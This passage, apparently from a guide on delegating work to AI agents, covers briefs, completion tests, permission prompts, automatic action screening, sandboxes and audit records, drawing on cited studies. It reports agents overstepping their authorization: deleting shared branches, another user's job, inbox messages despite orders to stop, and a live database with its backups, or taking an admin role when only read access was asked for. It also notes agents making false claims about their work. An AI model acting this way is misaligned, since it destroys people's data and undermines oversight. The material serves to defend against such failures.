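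The model also covers only a single task. In an extension, the worker checks in several rounds, but all of them concern the same output. The extension also assumes that each round has an independent chance of finding an error, which rerunning the same query would not provide. Over a real series of jobs, a company can reuse a check it has already written, which reduces the work of checking each job, and it gradually learns the agent's success rate from the results. Workers may also lose the skill they need to check, a possibility that Huang and colleagues leave to future work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, which makes sense only if somebody has checked enough of the earlier jobs to know how reliable the agent is.

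The weakest assumption seems to be that a redo succeeds 75% of the time regardless of what the AI produced. A person who has just read the agent's rule for matching customers may repeat its mistake in their own version. In one extension of the paper's model, the worker reuses part of the AI's output, but this only reduces the redo to 80% of its full cost and leaves its chance of success unchanged. Suppose instead that reading the AI's output lowers that chance to 50%. With manual work at 2.5, even a worker with α = 1 would then give the institution only about 6.7, slightly less than manual work would. Reading the output could also raise the chance of success, if the flawed output contains useful pieces.

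In the model, checking never leads someone to reject correct AI output. When Huang and colleagues fitted the model to data on radiologists, they therefore left out the 4.9% of cases in which a clinician seemed to have overruled a correct AI diagnosis. They worked through the fit for one clinician with 38 cases, who had a success rate of 45% alone and 39% with the AI's output. The AI's own rate was 37%. The fitted model classed this clinician as someone who should work without the AI. Huang and colleagues present this as an illustration of how to fit the model, and one clinician's data couldn't test it.

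### Whether the action can be undone

The model assumes that a worker who finds an error redoes the task, and that the failed attempt has no lasting effects. But an agent that acts through tools may already have deleted records or sent messages. Finding the error afterwards then no longer leads to a success, so the check has to come before the action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) also concludes that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it should get beforehand.

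*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes and suggests how much freedom to allow in each. The examples in the table come from the database illustration.

| Class | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Act freely | Count the rows in an old database |
| Restorable | Act, then notify | Change a private copy that has a backup |
| Compensable (a further step repairs it well enough, at a known cost) | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Add a table to the live database, where deleting it leaves a harmless trace |
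| Hard to recover | Ask each time | Remove employees' access to the old databases |
| Irreversible | Never act without authorisation | Delete the only copy, or e-mail the customers |

An earlier state can be restored exactly only if somebody recorded it in full, whoever is acting can write it back without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. A backup therefore can't undo a leak of the customer list. *When Agents Act Unwatched* gives a similar example, in which reverting a file does not retract a software release that contained it.

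An undo command may also fail to reverse a change, or may destroy someone else's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested several on small databases. One tool made each update permanent before it returned, so a later rollback command could not reverse it. They could restore the old values only where they had saved them beforehand. In another test, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action by deleting the table also destroyed that row. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so comparing it with the original would not have revealed the loss.

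These were a few prepared cases from a small laboratory, and they don't show how often recovery fails in practice. Which class a tool belongs in is also open to dispute. When Sufi rated 148 tools with an AI's help, his ratings matched the project's draft list for only 75, and he put most of the others in a less reversible class.

A reversible error may also become irreversible before anyone notices it. If the agent in the illustration merges a married couple's customer records into one, the company may not find out until one spouse complains months later. By then it may have deleted the backups and attached new orders to the merged record.

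### A rule for four cases

A check counts as easy here if it takes a small fraction of the effort of doing the job and would find the errors that matter. An action counts as reversible only if someone has tested how to undo it and would notice an error in time to do so.

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to check** | Delegate, and check every result before anyone relies on it. | Delegate the preparation. Check it before the irreversible step, which a person then authorises. |
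| **Costly to check** | Delegate if an undetected error would do little harm. Check a sample and keep the means of undoing the work. Otherwise, do it by hand. | Do it by hand, or change the job so that it falls into another case. |

These answers depend on the agent's success rate. If the agent fails most of the time, the person will usually have to start again after checking, even if the check takes little effort. The worker in the model also fails a quarter of the time when doing the job by hand, so irreversible manual work needs a check too.

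The database job falls into more than one case. At one minute per record, going through 40,000 records by hand would take about 667 hours, which practically rules out manual work. The merge belongs in the top left of the table while the agent works on copies, because the company can discard a bad result and start again, and can quickly run a query for missing customers. Switching the business over to the merged database belongs in the top right, because restoring the old databases would then erase any new orders. The company should run the query before the switch and keep the old databases afterwards.

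It takes a lot of work to check whether two similar records belong to the same person, because a query can't settle it. The company can reduce the number of these decisions it has to check by telling the agent to merge only clear matches and list the doubtful pairs for a person to decide. The records of couples who share an e-mail address would then stay separate until someone had looked at them.

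## Writing the instruction and the completion test

Delegating a job still requires deciding what the agent should do and what will count as done, and people leave some of these decisions to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). Claude therefore made about 30% of the planning decisions, which can include the completion test.

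Classifiers also rated how well each user seemed to understand the task and whether the session succeeded. A session counted as a "verified success" if the user was judged to have achieved their aim and there was at least one hard sign of it, such as passing tests. After adjusting for the kind of work, its estimated value and several other differences, 15% of sessions with users rated as novices were verified successes, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Occupation mattered less. About 30% of sessions were verified successes for people in software jobs, and about 26% for everyone else. One of Anthropic's examples of an expert is an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but can say exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce.

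AI models made all of these ratings from transcripts. Anthropic did not observe real-world outcomes, such as whether anyone later used the code, and it left out runs without an interactive user. The result may also be partly circular, because the classifier treated what users asked Claude to verify as a sign of expertise, and a user who asks for tests will probably have more passing tests in the transcript. The figures are consistent with the idea that clear instructions help, but they don't establish it.

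### The gap between a request and an authorization

A short request often states an aim but leaves the agent to choose the target and the means. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about a system that screens an agent's actions in place of a human approver, gives examples from the company's incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's.

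Both actions were related to the request, but neither user had given permission to delete those particular things. The screening system therefore treats everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. This rule is hard to apply, and in most of the failures Anthropic examined, the system detected the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

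The first user could have avoided the problem by asking for a list of the old branches on their own machine and telling the agent to delete nothing until they had chosen which ones to remove. Writing this into the request is safer than waiting for a permission prompt, since users accept 93% of those prompts.

### The parts of a brief

A brief needs a goal, a scope, a list of forbidden actions, a completion test, a list of evidence to return, and rules for when to stop and ask. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when some of this information is vague or missing. They wrote full instructions for 48 computer tasks, then removed the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the limits, or made them vague. Five models in four harnesses carried out 20,160 runs.

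| State of the instruction | Finished the task | Kept to the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Limits vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Without a clear *goal*, agents usually didn't finish. The figures somewhat overstate the harm, because agents that stopped to ask a question got no answer and their runs were counted as unfinished. Huang, Li and colleagues estimate that full answers would have raised the success rate without a clear goal from 12.5% to 36.6%, still less than half the rate with a complete instruction.

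The *scope* names the things the agent may act on. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 69 kinds of maintenance job on simulated software systems and varied only the wording. When the instruction named a unique target, the agent made the right change and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. When the instruction used a phrase that fitted several candidates, such as "the old one", the share fell to 8.6%. Agents often held back when given the vaguest references, but not reliably. The five combinations of model and harness acted in between 36% and 81% of these runs, with three acting in fewer than half. Wording that placed the job on a shared live system, where a mistake would spread, hardly changed how often agents acted.

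The models in that experiment were small or older ones, and the harness ran without approval prompts, so the rates don't predict accidents in ordinary use. Based on the experiment, Ji and colleagues recommend naming the exact resource, which takes little effort. They mention the company PocketOS, whose agent was reportedly working on a test system when it deleted the live database and its backups.

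A written scope also seems to restrain agents that already know their target. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a pilot by Qu and colleagues with 76 pairs of scenarios. The agent never acted outside the request when the instruction ended with a statement of what was authorised and what was out of scope. Without that statement, it did so in 17.1% of runs. Abdo and Brom gave each of their own agents a list of the files it could change. Across nine pieces of work, a comparison of the project folder before and after found only one undeclared change by those agents. The comparison was less reliable because another agent ran it and judged the result. That agent recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped work in only four, although it was instructed to stop every time. The study had no control group, and the two researchers ran all the work themselves.

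*Forbidden actions* need a separate list because an agent can do harm without leaving its scope, such as by sending a file it may read to an outside service. When the limits were missing in the *AM-Bench* runs, agents finished as often as before, but no run both finished and kept to the limits. This was partly because the tasks included tools that broke the limits and the scoring applied rules that nobody had told the agent. Still, a person who checked only whether the job was finished would have missed the violations. Agents also seldom asked about limits, and by the same method of estimation, answers to their questions would have raised success from zero to only 3.2%. Huang, Li and colleagues therefore advise users to state permitted operations and data access first. One developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) does this with a "change contract" that lists the allowed files, the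 expected behaviour and what the agent must not touch.

Without a *completion test*, the agent has to invent one, as the agent with the game-console chip did. Another developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* advises, "Write the definition of done before it starts." The test should be able to fail. "Make sure the merge works" can't fail, because the agent decides what "works" means.

The *evidence to return* might include the output of each test, the command that produced it and the files the agent changed. Without these, the person gets only a summary and has to search the transcript for the evidence behind it. It is also useful to ask specifically what the agent left unfinished or untested, because omissions are hard to spot. All this evidence still comes from the agent, so the person can use it to decide where to look, but it doesn't replace an independent check.

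### When the agent should ask

If the brief doesn't say when to *stop and ask*, the agent will probably guess or ask too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, withheld part of the instruction and supplied it at a fixed point in the run. Their measure was the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed. On one set of tasks with a missing goal, the results were:

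| When the agent learned the goal | Chance of success in three attempts |
|---|---|
| At the start | 80% |
| After 10% of the run | 78% |
| After 30% | 50% |
| After 50% | 44% |
| After 70% | 39% |
| Never | 40% |

Supplying missing information about inputs helped for longer, until about halfway through the run, perhaps because agents could discover some of it themselves. The samples were small, and the pattern was strongest on this one set of tasks.

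On their own, the agents didn't ask early enough. In 300 further sessions with a simulated user available, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude halfway through. These models are now old, but the newer ones in *AM-Bench* also asked rarely, in about one run in ten with three of the four harnesses. Ji and colleagues found that the harness matters too, with the same model asking in 31.8% of runs in one harness and 10.5% in another.

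Telling an agent to "ask if anything is unclear" may not be enough, since the models in *Ambig-SWE* (2025) struggled to distinguish complete instructions from incomplete ones. Weiss suggests telling the AI more directly to ask questions to get the information it needs. But according to *Asking What Matters* (2026), excess questions can take up the user's time without improving the result. A reasonable compromise is to have the agent ask everything it can before its first change, and to list in the brief the later events that require it to stop.

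### Reviewing the plan

In a plan review, the agent proposes its steps and the person corrects them before anything changes. It can bring out assumptions that neither of them would have thought to raise as questions. The procedure is as follows:

1. The person gives the agent the brief and permission to read but not write, and asks for a plan only.
2. The agent lists its steps, the files each one will change, its assumptions and how it will test the result. It adds any open questions with a suggested answer to each.
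3. The person compares every step with the brief, corrects the ones that conflict with it and answers the questions.
4. The agent revises the plan, and the person saves the approved version where the agent can't edit it.
5. The person allows the agent to make changes. If it later needs to depart from the plan, it stops and asks.

In the database example, step 2 might show that the agent plans to match customers by e-mail address alone, which would merge the records of couples who share an address. The person can correct that in one sentence before the run. Afterward, somebody would have to find and separate all those records.

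In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), the agent refers gaps it can't settle to a human operator, along with suggested resolutions, and the operator's decisions become part of the plan. A developer in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) asks for a plan without code because a vague request could otherwise lead to a lot of wasted work. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that approving a plan also changes the permission mode, sometimes to one that lets the agent edit files without asking. The person approving the plan should check which mode they are choosing.

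Evidence on whether plan review improves results is mixed. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Three of the agent's six plans were flawed. Some participants could edit the plans, while the rest had to use them unchanged.

Editing improved one flawed plan, which combined two currency transactions in a single step, so the agent carried out only one. The task never succeeded with the original plan and succeeded in 10% to 13% of cases when people could edit it. But editing made all three good plans worse on average. On a task about setting alarms, letting people edit the plan lowered the success rate from 89–95% to 75–82%. People were also poor at spotting flaws. Among those who saw the flawed plans but couldn't edit them, 79% to 97%, depending on the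 plan and group, trusted them to give a correct outcome. Editing did not make people's trust more accurate, and it increased mental demand and frustration.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, and the participants were paid to carry out tasks that weren't their own. Someone who knows the customers in a database should do better than a stranger reading a plausible list of steps. *Magentic-UI* (2025) supports this. Its agent's completion rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9% when a simulated user with extra information about the task helped with the plan and answered questions. That is a favourable case, because the user had the missing information and was always available. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) still lists the effect of written plans on real projects as an open question.

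Plan review is most likely to help when the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't. The reviewer should check each step against the brief and change a step only if they have a specific objection, since needless edits can damage a good plan.

### Which tests to show the agent

Showing the agent the completion test is useful because the agent can run it to find and fix its own errors. But the agent may also shape its work to pass the test without meeting the goal. For example, if it can see the expected answers, it could write special rules for those cases. A held-out test, which the agent can't see while it works, guards against this.

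The person should show the agent every requirement but hold back some of the test cases. Hiding a requirement only makes the agent guess, as happened in the *AM-Bench* runs with missing limits. For the database job, the brief should say that sharing an e-mail address doesn't make two people one customer. The company can then hold back 100 pairs of records that an employee has already labelled "same" or "different". These should include couples with a shared address, a father and son with the same name, and customers who changed their surname.

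The held-out cases need to be left out of the brief and stored where the agent can't access them. Ji and colleagues kept the project files in a folder that the agent could see and the expected results in one that it couldn't. If the agent fails on some pairs and the person shows it those pairs, they become visible tests, and the next attempt needs new held-out pairs.

### The brief for the database job

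The company in the illustration could give its agent this brief:

- *Goal.* Create a new table with one record per customer from databases A and B. Treat two records as the same customer only if the full name, the date of birth and either the e-mail or the postal address agree. If two records share an e-mail address, or a full name and postal address, but don't meet this rule, keep both and put them on a list of doubtful pairs.
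- *Scope.* Read the copies of A and B in the folder "old". Write only in the folder "new".
- *Forbidden actions.* Do not connect to the live databases, change the copies, send customer data outside the company or install software.
- *Completion test.* (a) The number of records in must equal the number of records out plus the number of logged duplicates. (b) Every old record number must appear exactly once, either in the new table or in the duplicate log. (c) Every logged duplicate must name the record it matches, and the pair must meet the matching rule. The company will run its own version of these tests on separate copies, along with further cases.
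- *Evidence to return.* Return the merge script, the duplicate log, the list of doubtful pairs, and the test results with the queries that produced them. List everything you did not finish or did not test.
- *When to stop and ask.* Before writing anything, ask your questions and present a plan for approval. Stop during the run if the meaning of a column is unclear, if more than 4,000 records look like duplicates, or if you need to do something this brief does not allow. If nobody answers, leave the work as it is and report it as incomplete.

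Suppose 40,000 records go in and 37,600 come out. The log must then contain exactly 2,400 duplicates. A customer with three old records accounts for one record in the new table and two in the log. If the agent had also lost 300 records through a dropped connection, the new table and the log would total only 39,700, and condition (a) would fail.

Condition (b) can detect errors that condition (a) misses because they cancel out, such as one lost record and another that the agent copied twice. Neither would detect the wrongly merged records of a couple, because the agent would log one spouse as a duplicate and the numbers would still balance. Condition (c) detects that error because the spouses' names differ.

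All three conditions can be met even when the matching rule is too strict. A customer who changed both her surname and her e-mail address would still have two records and would not appear on the list of doubtful pairs. The company would discover this from the held-out pairs if the employee had included such a customer in them.

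## Approving and interrupting actions during the run

A person can write limits into an agent's brief, but the agent may not keep to them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

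Five arrangements give a person more control than wording alone, and they can be combined.

| Arrangement | Main cost | What it catches | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | A person has to stay and read each prompt | Visibly wrong actions, while the person is still paying attention | Harm that doesn't show in the prompt |
| Approving selected actions | Someone has to choose the actions in advance | Risky steps that somebody foresaw | Risky steps that nobody foresaw |
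| Automatic screening by an AI model | Some computing, and an occasional block on harmless work | Destructive or unauthorised actions | Actions the user seems to have allowed, and harmless-looking mistakes |
| Working on a copy | Setting up the copy and reviewing the changes | Damage to files and data, before it reaches the originals | Leaks and messages to the outside |
| Watching and interrupting | A person's attention throughout the run | Work that is going in the wrong direction | A single fast action with lasting effects |

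### Approving every action

Careful approval takes a lot of time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on permission prompts. People took a median of 16 seconds per decision when they saw only a short description of the action, and 39 seconds when they also saw the user's restrictions and a log of the earlier steps. At those speeds, approving a run with 200 prompts would take between 54 minutes and a little over two hours.

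Few people seem to check each action carefully before approving it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Approving 97% of prompts doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless, and a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command. But about 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

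Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The rate was similar for developers who carefully read the agent's code (61%) and those who didn't (67%). It was higher among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both their awareness of problems and their approval habits. All these figures are based on developers' own accounts.

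The usual explanation is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts after answering many of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests pressure to deliver as another possible reason and warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust.

### The experiment with a planted command

Anthropic tested how well people notice danger in a stream of permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the prompt's text had changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, its automatic screening system.

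The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, and the rest of this table is calculated from these figures.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

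If each command had needed approval from both the testers and the automatic screen, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing to the screen.

People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click without reading may get through more prompts, which could explain part of the drop.

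The result needs some caution because Anthropic sells the product that won. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which could have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. And every planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas in real work the danger often depends on what the user has permitted, which is harder for both a person and a screen to judge. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough that these problems probably don't reverse it for people answering a long series of prompts, but we can't infer from it how well someone would do with a single important request and enough time to read it.

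### How automatic screening works and what it misses

In auto mode, standing rules let through actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. Before a riskier action takes effect, a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks actions, compares it with the user's instructions and a list of dangerous kinds of action. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons at length only about the actions it flags. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

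| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

The second step makes the system practical, since it would wrongly block fewer than one action in a run of 200, but it also lets more overreaching actions through. The 17% is about nine cases, and with a sample this small the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected cases that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

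This miss rate may be a better guide to ordinary work than the 11% in the later experiment, because it was measured on actions agents had really tried to take, but Anthropic has improved the classifier since then. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with deliberately ambiguous jobs, found a miss rate well above 17%.

When the screen blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. In one case at Anthropic, somebody asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The screen blocked the action because the role allowed more than the person had requested. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

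Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety system had flagged all the sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale of 0 to 10, where 7 was the level of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

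Users in this comparison chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience, projects and how much risk they took. The percentages also depend on how readily the safety system flagged sessions in each mode. As an invented example, suppose 24 sessions in each mode did serious harm, but the system flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions. The rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the same number of sessions did serious harm. The planted commands are better evidence because the testers and the screen judged the same commands.

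Anthropic doesn't claim that screening can replace a careful person. In its earlier account, it calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews each action before approving it, and its August announcement still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that screening is better than constant prompts but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

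Auto mode appeals to users mainly because it interrupts them less. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. This figure comes from the vendor and measures convenience. People may now be using auto mode without having chosen it, since the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

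### Approving only selected actions

A person can reduce the number of prompts by setting rules in advance. For example, they might let an agent read files without asking, require it to ask before sending a message, and forbid it to delete anything. Yan compared such rules with two other arrangements in an experiment with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

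| | Approve every action | AI reviews first, person decides the rest | Person's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The participants' own rules did worst, mostly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left the decision to a later prompt. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

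The AI reviewer sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who still approved 46% of them. A screening step that passes every doubtful action to a person therefore depends on that person's judgement. In Claude Code, most blocked actions go back to the agent instead.

Nobody in the study had real money or messages at stake, and some of the unrequested actions were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. After the random assignment had ended, Yan also recruited some people for only the group with rules. The study still suggests a practical approach of forbidding whatever the job can't need, allowing whatever can do no harm, and reserving "ask" for the few steps in between. "Always allow" also deserves some care, since *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that such rules silently widen what the agent can do.

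The remaining prompts work better if they show what an action will lead to. A prompt to run a script called "merge" doesn't show what the script will change. Sometimes the harm comes from several steps together. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a person who sees only the last request has no reason to refuse.

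Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of them unsafe. The volunteers worked in four groups of 20, and each group saw a different kind of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
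| Also the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

More information helped, but it about doubled the time taken and led to a few more refusals of harmless requests. The last version's advantage over the full log could be due to chance, and the two did equally badly when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory.

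Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The comparison is loose because the people and the requests were different. The volunteers also made only twelve decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe, which probably kept them alert. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts also show whether the user can reverse an action, since two actions of the same type may carry very different risks.

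### Working on a copy

If an agent works on a copy, most mistakes are easy to undo, so most actions don't need an approval prompt. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 207 of which described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. In 42% of those 207, the harm went beyond the project folder. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. People are more likely to post about bad losses than small ones, so these figures don't show how often accidents in general are permanent.

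Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the original files until the user accepts them. The agent can't accept its own changes. After each command, it sees a list of the files that changed and can go back to an earlier state.

The tests of YoloFS used eleven tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code checker that deleted two files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in only one task. With it, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it assumed the changes were a normal part of the job, even when a script deleted the source folder while preparing a program for release. The original files in that task were still safe, but only because nobody had accepted the changes yet. The tests didn't involve real users, so they don't show how many people would have noticed the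 missing folder in the final list.

Having the agent work on a copy of the files can also reduce the number of prompts. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and succeeded about equally often. Codex ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files a command can reach, and also needed the user 0.4 times per task.

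Sandboxes that isolate an agent sometimes block legitimate work, such as running a project's tests, and people respond by switching them off. One user in the reports turned off deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Isolation also does little to prevent leaks if the agent can still connect to the outside. A copied customer list contains the same private data as the original, so the agent working on it should have no way to send it anywhere.

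### Watching and interrupting

Some people approve fewer actions and step in when the work goes wrong. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for new users.

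Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with active monitoring. That is plausible, but the study mentions other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Manual approval was also the default at the time, so new users may not have changed it yet. And users who approve each action have less reason to interrupt, because they can refuse the next prompt instead. The figures don't show how many serious errors either group caught.

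Most interruptions don't seem to be emergency stops. An AI model sorted 500,000 of them by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed gave similar reasons. Of all respondents, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

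Interrupting therefore suits errors that build up over several steps. It works poorly when a deletion takes less than a second, or when the person is doing something else during a long run. An agent can also stop itself, and on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. But an agent has no reason to stop if it doesn't recognise its mistake.

A reliable stop control shouldn't depend on the agent obeying a message. The person can end the harness program or revoke the agent's login, and should test the method before the run.

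### Permissions for the database job

The company in the illustration can let its agent work freely on copies and require human approval only for the one step that affects the business. It should enforce the limits through the agent's login and network access, so they don't depend on the agent following the brief.

| Action | Permission |
|---|---|
| Read the copies of databases A and B | Allowed without a prompt |
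| Write, change or delete files in the folder "new" | Allowed without a prompt |
| Change the copies, install software or connect to the internet | Blocked |
| Connect to the live databases | Blocked, because the agent has no login for them |
| Replace the live databases with the merged one | One approval by a named person, who then runs the change |
| Delete the old databases or their backups | Not part of this job |

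The ban on internet access applies to the agent's commands, but the harness still needs to connect to the AI model, so the company also has to decide whether the model's provider may process the customer data.

A program outside the agent's control can count the duplicates and stop the run at 4,000, the limit in the brief, so nobody needs to watch the screen. If it stops the run a little late, the company loses only some work done on a copy.

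Before the live change, somebody should test the backup by restoring it on a separate machine, counting the records and opening those of a few customers they know. They should also time the restore, because a backup that takes nine hours to restore may be of little use to a shop that is open. The agent's login must not give access to the backup, or one mistake could destroy both the data and the backup.

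The request for approval could then read:

- *Change:* replace live databases A and B (40,000 records) with the merged database (37,600 records).
- *Evidence:* the results of the company's own tests on this exact version.
- *Effect on others:* the newsletter system must switch to the new customer numbers at the same time.
- *Way back:* restore the tested backup, which takes 25 minutes. Any orders placed after the switch must be saved separately first.

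The approver should read the request while there is still time to refuse it. The approval covers only the versions of the script and merged data in the request. If anyone changes either afterwards, the company runs its tests again and asks for a new approval.

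## Comparing the agent's report with the record of its actions

When a run ends, the person can usually compare the agent's report with the transcript kept by the harness. The systems the agent worked on may also have kept logs. Checking the report against these records can reveal false claims that the finished work would not, such as a claim about a test the agent never ran.

### Who writes each record

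A record is stronger evidence the less the agent could influence its contents. The table starts with the weakest.

| Record | Who writes it | What it can prove | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | The agent | What the agent claims | Whatever the agent left out or got wrong |
| Transcript | The harness | Which tool calls the agent made, in what order, and what each tool returned | What happened inside a script, unless the script printed it, and effects that no tool returned |
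| Version history | The version-control program | Which lines differ between two saved versions of a project | Unsaved changes and files outside the project |
| Database audit log | The database server | Which login changed which records, and when | Whether the change was right |
| Payment or delivery receipt | The outside service | That the service accepted a payment or message, and for whom | Whether anyone owed the money or read the message |

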